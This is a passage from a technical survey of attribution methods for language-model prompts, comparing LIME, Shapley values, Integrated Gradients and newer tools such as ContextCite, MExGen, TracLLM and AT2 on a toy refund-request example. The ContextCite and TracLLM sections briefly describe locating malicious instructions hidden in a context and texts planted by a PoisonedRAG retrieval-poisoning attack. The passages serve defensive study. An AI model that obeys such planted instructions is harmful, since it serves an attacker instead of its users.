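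LIME with its own sampling and kernel doesn't produce an average of this kind, which is how D could score 0.72 there.

Integrated Gradients uses only points where every sentence has the same strength, never partial sets. At half strength, the slope for A is 3 under f and 4.5 under g. Differences like this add up, and A's final scores under f and g end up 1.2 apart.

Redundancy explains the whole gap between LIME and the Shapley values in this example. As a formula, the rule is 12ac + 12bc − 12abc, and the last term is there because A and B report the same damage. Without that term, both methods would give scores of 6, 6, 12 and 0. The term lowers the scores of A, B and C by 3 each under equal-weight LIME, by 4 each under Shapley values and by 12 each under leave-one-out.

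More repetition brings the methods' scores closer together, but it also pushes the score of each repeated sentence toward zero. If the customer reports the damage in five interchangeable sentences, each has a Shapley value of 0.4 and C has 10. Equal-weight LIME gives about 0.4 and 11.6, and leave-one-out gives 0 and 12. An analyst who sees five scores near zero should delete all five sentences together before concluding that the damage didn't matter.

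### When the scores must agree

If the model is linear, all the methods in the table give feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), its weight times its distance from the baseline. For v = 2a + 2b + 8c, that means 2, 2, 8 and 0. A sentence then adds the same amount to every set and has the same slope at every point, so it makes no difference how a method weights them. (LIME also needs enough varied masks and no ridge penalty.)

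The result also holds for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that only one set of scores for such a model satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums).

Scores from two methods are comparable only if the methods use the same baseline. In a linear model, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 3 scores 6 against a baseline of 0 and 4 against a baseline of 1. Comparisons on text often use different baselines, for example when SHAP deletes a word and Integrated Gradients gradually changes the word's embedding into that of a padding token.

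When the methods use the same target, features and baseline and are calculated exactly, they disagree only if the features interact. They can also agree when features interact, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do on f, where A, B and C all interact.

### Owen's link between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

That agreement follows from a theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Suppose an analyst keeps each sentence i independently with probability pᵢ. The average output is then

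F(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) · Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ),

where the sum runs over all sets S, the first product over the sentences in S and the second over the rest. F is called the multilinear extension of v, because it is a straight line in each probability when the others are fixed. As stated in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Owen's theorem is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) dt.

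The right-hand side is Integrated Gradients applied to F, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. To see why it equals the Shapley value, let every sentence arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. If sentence i arrives at time t, each of the others is already there with probability t. The slope of F at t is the average amount that i adds when it arrives at t. Random arrival times put the sentences in a random order, so averaging over t gives the average amount that i adds over all orders.

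This also gives a way to estimate Shapley values, and *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses it. The analyst draws t, keeps each of the other sentences with probability t, and records what sentence i adds. The procedure follows the same straight path as Integrated Gradients, but every prompt along the way consists of whole sentences.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) proves that a set of outputs has exactly one multilinear extension. For the refund request, that extension is f, so the theorem doesn't apply to g. It may not apply to a language model either, because training doesn't force the output at half strength to be an average over real prompts.

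Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for every baseline and input only if the model is a multilinear function plus a separate function of each feature. The condition is looser for one fixed baseline and input. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that the scores then also match when each interaction is a product that treats its features identically, such as cos(x₁)cos(x₂), or a sum of such products.

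For example, squaring only a and b in the refund rule gives g and changes the scores. Squaring c as well gives 12c²(a² + b² − a²b²), and the scores return to 2, 2, 8 and 0 because the sentences still fade in together, only at a different speed. There is no reason to expect the embeddings of "broken" and "30 days" to fade in together inside a real network.

### Different neighbourhoods, different losses

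Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, place eight methods in one framework. Each method, they argue, finds the simple model that best imitates the real one near the input:

g* = argmin over g of E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ].

The random variable ξ determines how to edit the input x, and the loss ℓ measures how far the surrogate g is from the model f on the edited input.

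| Method | Edited inputs | What the surrogate must match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Masks, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Masks, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
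| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The eighth method, C-LIME, uses the same noisy copies but matches outputs.

A suitable regression would return the same scores as Integrated Gradients, although the method doesn't run one. A linear surrogate has one fixed slope per feature, and the mean of a set of changing slopes is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from them. This is an "approximation" only in a fairly weak sense, since any average is a least-squares fit to something. The framework is more useful for comparing the columns, because any difference in them can change the scores.

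Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Unless the model is itself simple, a surrogate that fits it well in one neighbourhood will fit it badly in some other neighbourhood. For example, the leave-one-out scores for the refund prompt correspond to the surrogate 12c, which matches the model exactly on the full prompt and all four single deletions. For C alone, however, the surrogate predicts 12 and the model gives 0. The theorem has limited practical importance, because the badly fitted neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody cares about.

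The choice of test can decide which method performs best. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were best at identifying unimportant features when the researchers replaced low-ranked features with zero. SmoothGrad and plain gradients were best when the researchers added random noise to those features instead.

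They advise choosing a method that exactly recovers the model when the model is simple enough. For binary inputs, which are either present or absent, this leaves LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. For continuous inputs they prefer SmoothGrad, plain gradients or C-LIME, because on a linear model Integrated Gradients returns the weight times the input rather than the weight. The advice on continuous inputs is less convincing, because a weight measures how steeply the output responds to a feature, whereas an attribution is supposed to measure how much the feature contributed. The advice on binary inputs is sound for sentences, and it fits the finding that Integrated Gradients can give different scores for two models that produce the same output on every real prompt.

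### How often methods disagree, and what practitioners do

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

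Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement: the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement: the share that are also in the same position.
- Sign agreement: the share in common that also have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement: the share with both the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation: Spearman's correlation between the rankings of a chosen set of features.
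- Pairwise rank agreement: the share of pairs of chosen features that both explanations put in the same order.

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and plain gradients on four datasets: two tabular, one of news text and one of images. COMPAS, a tabular dataset about criminal defendants, has only seven features, so they could run Kernel SHAP on all 128 masks, which removed sampling error from the Shapley values. Even so, for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on text.

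On the news texts, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. This overstates the disagreement, because two lists can contain the same eleven words and still have a rank agreement of 0 if no word is in the same position in both. For a text of average length, about 44 words, random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02. Feature agreement can make methods look more alike than they are, because with seven features and k = 5 it can't fall below 0.6.

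The results on images show how much the choice of features matters. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions of a picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed poorly. Part of the "disagreement problem" therefore arises because the first pair measures how steeply the output changes with each input, while the second measures how much each input contributes to the output. This difference would persist even for a linear model.

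In a separate user study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, but the researchers had picked pairs with various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't show how common disagreement is. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. Their reasons included the method's theory or recent publication (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

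Fourteen participants said they had met disagreement in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% who use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do is 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small, but the answers are still worrying, because choosing the explanation that matches intuition favors plausibility and would discard an explanation that reveals a model relying on something unexpected.

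*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement between methods a setting that is adjusted when the model is trained. This could help someone who is free to choose the model, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

### Disagreement on text

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared methods on DistilBERT and on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They used five datasets, three trained copies of each model and 500 texts per copy. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.286 means that two methods rank about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

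| Dataset | LIME and IG, DistilBERT | LIME and IG, BiLSTM | GradientSHAP and IG, DistilBERT | GradientSHAP and IG, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.105 | 0.654 | 0.550 | 0.941 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.286 | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.971 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.179 | 0.328 | 0.478 | 0.814 |
| Quora (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.141 | 0.210 | 0.467 | 0.742 |
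| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.153 | 0.267 | 0.393 | 0.654 |

The GradientSHAP columns suggest that estimation error accounts for part of this disagreement. With the same single baseline, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients estimate nearly the same quantity, so their τ should be close to 1, but on DistilBERT it is only about 0.4 to 0.55. This makes the even lower τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients less surprising, though the remaining gap is still large.

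Methods with similar names can also disagree. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, are both presented as approximations of Shapley values, but on SST-2 the τ between them was 0.04 for DistilBERT and 0.81 for the BiLSTM.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs that hardly matter. In one SST-2 sentence, the average τ across methods was 0.01, yet almost all of them highlighted the word "technically". Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by their agreement with other methods, since there may be no single ideal ranking. That follows from their results, but their alternative, having people check whether explanations match human intuition, has the same weakness as the intuitive choices in Krishna and colleagues' study.

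More recently, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) found Integrated Gradients more stable than Kernel SHAP for DistilBERT on SST-2. This adds little evidence because the evaluation was qualitative and reported no scores. The SHAP setup also needed reshaped inputs, which may have caused some of the instability.

### A guide to choosing

There is no ground truth for importance, as Hama and colleagues point out, so choosing a method means choosing a definition of importance. The analyst should first decide which question to answer. Access to the model and available compute then determine how well the analyst can answer it. The figures below are for a prompt of twenty sentences.

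| Method | Question it answers | Access | Model runs | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What changes if I delete this sentence? | Outputs | 21 | Not in general |
| LIME | Which linear rule best predicts the output after edits of this kind? | Outputs | 5,000 by default | No |
| Shapley values, all masks | How much does a sentence add, averaged over all orders? | Outputs | 1,048,576 | Yes |
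| Shapley values, 100 orders and their reverses | The same, estimated | Outputs | 3,802 | Yes, even if the scores are wrong |
| Integrated Gradients | How does the output build up as the input fades in from the baseline? | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300, with gradients | Yes, up to numerical error |

Leave-one-out suits a customer or auditor who wants to know whether one sentence made the difference, because it measures that directly. Shapley values are better for dividing credit among sentences that may repeat each other. LIME suits someone who wants to predict the effect of further edits, if the kernel gives more weight to the edits they have in mind. Integrated Gradients is most attractive when there are hundreds of features and the analyst has the model's weights.

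All of these methods can be used if the analyst has access to the model's gradients. If the model returns only probabilities, Integrated Gradients cannot be used. If it returns only text, the analyst can run each prompt many times and use the share of replies that say "pay the refund" as the target score. With 100 replies per prompt, that share has a standard error of up to 0.05, so a change of less than about 0.14 is hard to tell from noise. Leave-one-out on twenty sentences then takes 2,100 replies and the sampled Shapley values take 380,200, so leave-one-out is usually the only practical choice.

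If the prompt is short enough to run the model on every mask, the analyst can calculate leave-one-out, equal-weight LIME and Shapley values from the same outputs. Any differences between them come only from how each method weights those outputs.

An analyst who wants to report the scores as shares of the output needs a method that satisfies completeness, either Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. Ranking sentences or finding the effect of a deletion doesn't require completeness.

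If two runs of LIME with different seeds differ as much as LIME and SHAP do, the difference between LIME and SHAP is not evidence that the methods themselves disagree. Testing whether two sentences are substitutes requires deleting them together as well as separately. If deleting both lowers the output by more than the sum of the two separate drops, each sentence was at least partly compensating when only the other was deleted. An input of twenty sentences has 190 pairs to test.

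## Scoring sentences instead of words

The features in the refund request have been sentences from the start, but attribution software for text usually scores tokens. An analyst can get sentence scores in two ways. The first, which *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calls the indirect method, scores the tokens and then combines the scores within each sentence. The direct method treats each sentence as a single feature and removes it whole.

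The direct method has far fewer masks to sample from. A prompt of ten sentences and 200 tokens has 1,024 sentence masks but about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ token masks. The indirect method mainly suits gradient methods, because they already produce a score for every token.

### Combining token scores

The obvious ways to combine token scores are to add them, to average them or to add their absolute values. Suppose a prompt has three sentences with these token scores:

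| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Long, small positive scores | 0.25 for each of 20 tokens | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Long, noisy scores | 0.3 for ten tokens, −0.3 for ten | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The token scores and the three sentence sums both add up to 9, so summing preserves completeness. The means add up to 1.25 and the absolute sums to 15, so neither of those methods preserves it.

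The mean favours short sentences. Adding four irrelevant tokens to the short sentence would halve its mean but leave its sum at 4. The absolute sum favours long sentences, because small errors in the token scores add up instead of cancelling. It also doesn't show whether a sentence counted for or against the output. The plain sum is the best default. It can still rank a long sentence first because of many small contributions, as in the second row, but that is correct if the contributions are real.

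With gradient methods, the analyst first has to combine the scores within each token's embedding into one score per token. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the way this is done has a large effect. Zaman and Belinkov gave multilingual models the same texts in English and four other languages and correlated the scores of matching words. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation was 0.19 when they averaged over the embedding and 0.61 when they used the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For gradient times input, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.72.

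That is not a good reason to use the L2 norm for sentence scores. The norm discards signs and breaks completeness, and its scores could agree across languages simply because certain words always have large gradients. Averaging over an embedding's dimensions does less harm than averaging over a sentence, because all embeddings in a model have the same number of dimensions and the average is therefore the sum divided by a constant.

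### Why the two methods differ

Suppose the analyst merges A and B, the two sentences about the broken blender, into one feature, so that they are kept or removed together. The refund then needs both the merged feature and C. Whichever is added second gets all 12 points, so each has a Shapley value of 6. When A and B are scored separately, their Shapley values add up to 4, and C's is 8.

| Method | A + B, scored separately | C | A and B as one feature | C |
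|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| LIME, all masks, equal weight | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients on f | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Only Integrated Gradients gives the same result whether the analyst groups the features before or after the calculation, because all the features fade in together along its path. If s is the strength of the merged feature, the rule becomes 12c(2s − s²), and the scores are again 4 and 8.

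The same thing happens when tokens are combined into sentences. Suppose C works only if the model sees both "30" and "days". The Shapley values are then 5 for each of those words and 1 each for A and B, so C's total rises from 8 to 10. If C had eight indispensable words, its total would be 11.73. If it had two words and either was enough on its own, its total would be 6. Adding Shapley values for tokens therefore gives higher scores to sentences with many indispensable words, even when every sentence as a whole has the same effect as before.

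Zafar and colleagues justify summing token scores by appealing to completeness and the common assumption that features are independent. Completeness guarantees that the sentence totals add up to 12, but it doesn't determine how the 12 points are divided. The direct method is better for measuring what whole sentences contribute, because the analyst removes the same units that receive the scores.

### An early comparison of sentences and tokens

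The experiments in *More Than Words* predate the methods for long prompts described below. Zafar and colleagues mostly used SHAP to explain four classifiers from the BERT family on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They replaced removed text with the token for unknown words.

They first compared two copies of each classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. A robust explanation should be similar for both copies. To measure overlap, they listed the top 25% of features in each explanation and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Sentences had a higher median overlap than tokens in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. All four exceptions were on Wikipedia.

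They then compared each trained classifier with a version whose upper layers had random weights. Lower overlap is better in this test, and sentences had a lower median overlap than words in 10 of 12 combinations. With Integrated Gradients, sentences did better in most cases on the comparison between trained copies but worse on the comparison with the randomized version.

The result for untrained models is weaker than it looks. The top quarters of two unrelated rankings of several hundred tokens overlap by about 14%. For two unrelated rankings of eight sentences, the median overlap is 0, because the top two sentences in one ranking are usually both different from the top two in the other. Sentences would therefore score about 14 percentage points lower by chance, and eight of the ten reported advantages were between 5 and 17 points.

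Sentence scores also varied less than token scores when Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same input. The median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 points higher for sentences in all 12 combinations. This is expected, because the sampling budget of more than 2,048 masks covers every possible mask for a text of up to eleven sentences. When they instead computed sentence scores by adding up SHAP's token scores, the sums often varied more than the token scores did.

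In a separate test, crowd workers labelled film reviews and Wikipedia articles that had the top tokens, the top sentences or nothing highlighted.

| Accuracy of the labels | No highlights | Tokens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The advantage of sentences over tokens wasn't statistically significant, though the paper calls it significant. The p-values were 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, people did best with no highlights. The experiment gives some reason to think sentences are easier to use than scattered words, but it doesn't test whether the highlights match what the classifier used.

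### Ways to remove a sentence

The remaining sentences may refer to one that the analyst has deleted. Without A ("The blender arrived broken"), the letter begins with B ("It was already in pieces when I opened the box"), and "it" no longer has a clear referent. The toy rule treats A and B as interchangeable, but with a real model A might score higher because it names the blender.

| Removal | Effect on grammar | Effect on reference |
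|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The other sentences stay intact | "It" or "the second reason" may refer to nothing |
| Mask or unknown tokens | The prompt contains a run of tokens unlike normal text | The reference is still lost, but the gap is visible |
| Neutral replacement | The prompt stays fluent | The replacement can preserve the reference |

"I bought a blender from you" would be a neutral replacement for A. B then makes sense, and A's score reflects only the report of damage. But the replacement becomes part of the baseline. If the analyst instead wrote "I bought a blender from you last week", the replacement would also supply some of the information in C.

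Unnatural inputs, which Zaman and Belinkov also warn about, are a bigger problem when sentences are replaced with mask tokens than when they are deleted. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that deletes text. In the paper's 2024 version, MExGen instead replaced text with mask tokens or with text from a language model. If deletion and replacement give a sentence very different scores, reading the edited prompts will often show why.

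### Turning an answer into a target score

If the model's token probabilities are available, the usual target is the probability of the original answer. The analyst generates this answer only once, from the full prompt. For each edited prompt, the analyst runs the model on that prompt followed by the original answer and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

MExGen uses the average log-probability per token. Dividing by the length of the answer changes the scale of the scores but not their order, because the answer is the same for every mask. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit of the answer's probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit. A rise in p from 0.50 to 0.99 adds 0.68 to the log-probability but 4.60 to the logit. For a long answer, p is tiny, so the logit and the log-probability are nearly equal.

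The target can also be one statement within the answer. The analyst uses the probability of that statement given the prompt and everything the model wrote before it. Including that earlier text can hide the prompt's influence. If the reply begins "The blender was broken and the claim is in time", the model may predict "so the shop should pay" from that opening, even with A, B and C deleted.

If the model returns only text, the analyst can generate a new answer for each edited prompt and measure its similarity to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several measures:

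- Sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two answers.
- BERTScore compares the answers using embeddings of their individual tokens.
- BARTScore is the probability that another language model would produce the original answer from the new one. SUMM does the same with a summarisation model.
- Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

The choice matters because an embedding may place sentences with opposite meanings close together when they share nearly all their words, as "The shop should pay" and "The shop should not pay" do. Log NLI is designed to catch such differences in meaning.

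For a summarisation model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that scores based on log-probability had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores based on the text measures. Sim and BERTScore correlated at 0.91 with each other. Log-probability scores performed best when judged by the other measures, so the researchers recommend log-probability where it is available. BERTScore came closest to it among the text-only measures.

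Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, of whom 57% thought BERTScore gave the more faithful explanation and 35% chose log-probability. The researchers acknowledge that participants could judge only how convincing the explanations looked, so the result is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### ContextCite

ContextCite scores the sentences of a context, such as a set of articles that a language model uses to answer a question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want to find the sentences that led the model to make a statement, which are not always sentences that support it. If the model misreads a sentence, for example, no sentence may support its answer, but ContextCite should still find the misread sentence.

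The algorithm is a version of LIME:

1. Draw a number of random masks, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
2. For each mask, delete the sentences marked 0 and compute the probability of the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to a logit.
4. Fit a linear surrogate with the lasso and use its weights as the scores.

There is no kernel, so a context with half its sentences missing counts as much as one with a single sentence missing. The lasso keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression couldn't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the lasso can estimate them well if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true even in long contexts, where few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of 2 or more when removed.

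ContextCite was tested with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. One measure was how far the log-probability of the model's original response fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. Attention weights came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi.

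It also did well on the linear datamodeling score. This score is the rank correlation, over random masks, between the summed scores of the kept sentences and the actual probability. ContextCite has an advantage here because it fits its surrogate to the same kind of masks, so the removal test is the fairer comparison.

In another experiment, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. This is an easy case for a sparse surrogate because a single sentence controls the answer.

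Redundant sentences are harder to score. For the refund request, with every mask used once and no penalty, the surrogate's weights are 3, 3, 9 and 0, the same as equal-weight LIME's. A lasso penalty lowers each weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. Taking off 2 points leaves 1, 1, 7 and 0, and taking off 3 leaves 0, 0, 6 and 0. A and B then both have zero weight, although the refund depends on having at least one of them. A zero from ContextCite may therefore mean that a sentence repeats another one.

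### MExGen

MExGen reduces the computation needed for long inputs by starting with large units and splitting only the important ones. It might score paragraphs, then the sentences of the top paragraphs, then the phrases or words of the top sentences. At each stage, it rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. It then splits the units whose scores are among the k highest and reach a set threshold.

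This can miss redundant text. Shapley values of 2, 2, 8 and 0 become −0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1, so with a threshold of 0, MExGen would split C into words but leave A and B whole. The explanation would then not show which words in A and B reported the damage.

MExGen can score units with leave-one-out, C-LIME (a version of LIME), or L-SHAP, which estimates each unit's Shapley value from removals near that unit. C-LIME uses only 5 or 10 model runs per unit, so twenty sentences need 100 or 200 runs instead of LIME's default of 5,000. It also limits how many units are removed at once, which keeps the edited inputs close to the original.

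With a limit of one removed sentence per mask, a linear surrogate can only reproduce leave-one-out scores. With a limit of two and equal weight on every permitted mask, C-LIME gives the refund request scores of 3.4, 3.4, 11.4 and −0.6, because one of the masks now removes both A and B. But if five sentences reported the damage, no permitted mask would remove them all, and each would score 0. The limit should be at least as large as the number of repetitions the analyst expects.

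Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with the SHAP library's partition explainer on summarisation (XSUM and CNN/DM) and question answering (SQuAD). They removed the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. Higher values are better, but the rows use different scales.

| Dataset and model | Partition explainer | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
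|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

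MExGen does best in seven of eight rows, but leave-one-out is nearly as good as C-LIME and L-SHAP. Much of the gain may therefore come from using phrases and sentences as units, since the partition explainer forms its own spans of tokens. In the one direct comparison with ordinary LIME, using the same units and number of runs, C-LIME was clearly better. That test favours C-LIME somewhat, because removing the top-scoring 20% of a text leaves it close to the original input, where C-LIME takes its samples.

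The researchers also asked language models to rank the parts of their own input by importance. MExGen did at least as well as these rankings in every comparison, and usually much better. But for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM, the model's own ranking scored 13.5, the same as leave-one-out and close to C-LIME's 14.1.

### SentenceSHAP

Hwang, West and Shwartz (2025) developed SentenceSHAP in *BOTTLEHUMOR* to find out which sentences in a prompt help a model explain a joke. The procedure they describe removes one sentence at a time and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. A sentence's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that leave it out. Despite the name, these scores aren't Shapley values, because the procedure never removes more than one sentence at once.

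With the toy score in place of similarity, the refund request scores 12 without A, 12 without B, 0 without C and 12 without D. The three prompts that contain A average 8, and the one without it scores 12, so A gets 8 − 12 = −4. B and D also get −4, and C gets 12.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceSHAP as described | −4 | −4 | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
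| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

When the procedure uses all n single deletions, each score equals n / (n − 1) times the difference between the sentence's leave-one-out score and the average leave-one-out score. The scores always sum to 0, which violates efficiency, and D's −4 violates the dummy axiom. The method ranks sentences in the same order as leave-one-out, so it can still identify a sentence whose removal changes the answer. But a negative score doesn't show that a sentence worked against the answer. Including larger deletions wouldn't fully fix the method. With all sixteen masks, the same difference of averages gives 3, 3, 9 and 0, which are the equal-weight LIME scores.

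### TracLLM

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a long context for the K texts that contributed most to an output. It divides the context into about 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits those in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until each group contains a single text. For 200 texts and K = 5, the search takes about six rounds with at most ten groups in each.

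Wang and colleagues designed it partly to handle redundancy. In their example, the context contains both a television series' genuine release date and a malicious instruction to output the same date. Leave-one-out misses both, just as it misses A and B. Testing each text alone instead misses texts that matter only in combination. "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together show that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does so alone. For the refund request, testing each sentence alone would give every sentence a score of 0.

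TracLLM can use Shapley sampling to score the groups, but it averages only the largest increases, for example the top 20%. In the refund request, A adds 12 in 4 of the 24 orders and nothing in the rest. Averaging the four largest increases gives A, B and C 12 each and D 0. These scores sum to 36, so they are no longer Shapley values and can't serve as shares of the output. After an attack, an investigator needs to find every text that could have produced the output, and the scores are well suited to that. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, TracLLM found 89% of the texts planted by an attack called PoisonedRAG.

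### AT2

AT2 learns to predict the effect of removing a sentence, so it doesn't need to repeat the removals for each new prompt. Language models contain many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Averaging the attention weights of all heads gives unreliable scores, so Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn a coefficient for each head. A sentence's score is the attention its tokens receive while the model writes the answer, summed across heads using these coefficients as weights.

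To learn the coefficients, they removed random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times per example, by blocking the model's attention to those parts. This leaves the text in place but requires access to the model's internals. Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new prompt takes less than half the time of one run.

In the AT2 paper's tests, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate surrogate to each example with many removals. It worked on sentences even though it was trained on tokens, and training it on general examples worked about as well as training it on the task itself.

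The costs for a context of 98 sentences compare as follows:

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 99 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| C-LIME on all sentences | 490 to 980 |
| LIME's default | 5,000 |
| AT2 | Less than the cost of one, after about 64,000 for training |

Including training, AT2 uses less compute than ContextCite with 32 runs only after about 2,000 explanations of the same model. For a few prompts, or for a model available only through a text interface, removing sentences is still the practical choice.

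## From a score to a yes-or-no label

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each sentence a number, but people often want a list of the sentences that mattered. None of the three methods includes a rule for making that list, so the analyst has to add one, such as "mark every sentence with a positive score". The choice of rule can change the list as much as the choice of method does. For the refund request, common rules mark all three sentences, C with either A or B, or C alone, even though a prompt that contains only C gets a score of 0.

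### Binary inputs, real scores and binary verdicts

The word "binary" can describe the inputs a method tries, the scores it returns or the verdict an analyst draws from them.

| Method | Inputs during scoring | Scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Each feature present or absent | Real numbers | None |
| Kernel SHAP | Each feature present or absent | Real numbers | None |
| Integrated Gradients | Embeddings scaled between baseline and input | Real numbers | None |

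LIME uses binary inputs, in which each part is either present or absent, but its scores are still real numbers. Rounding Integrated Gradients scores to 0 or 1 gives each part a yes-or-no label, although the scores are still calculated using embeddings partway between the baseline and the input.

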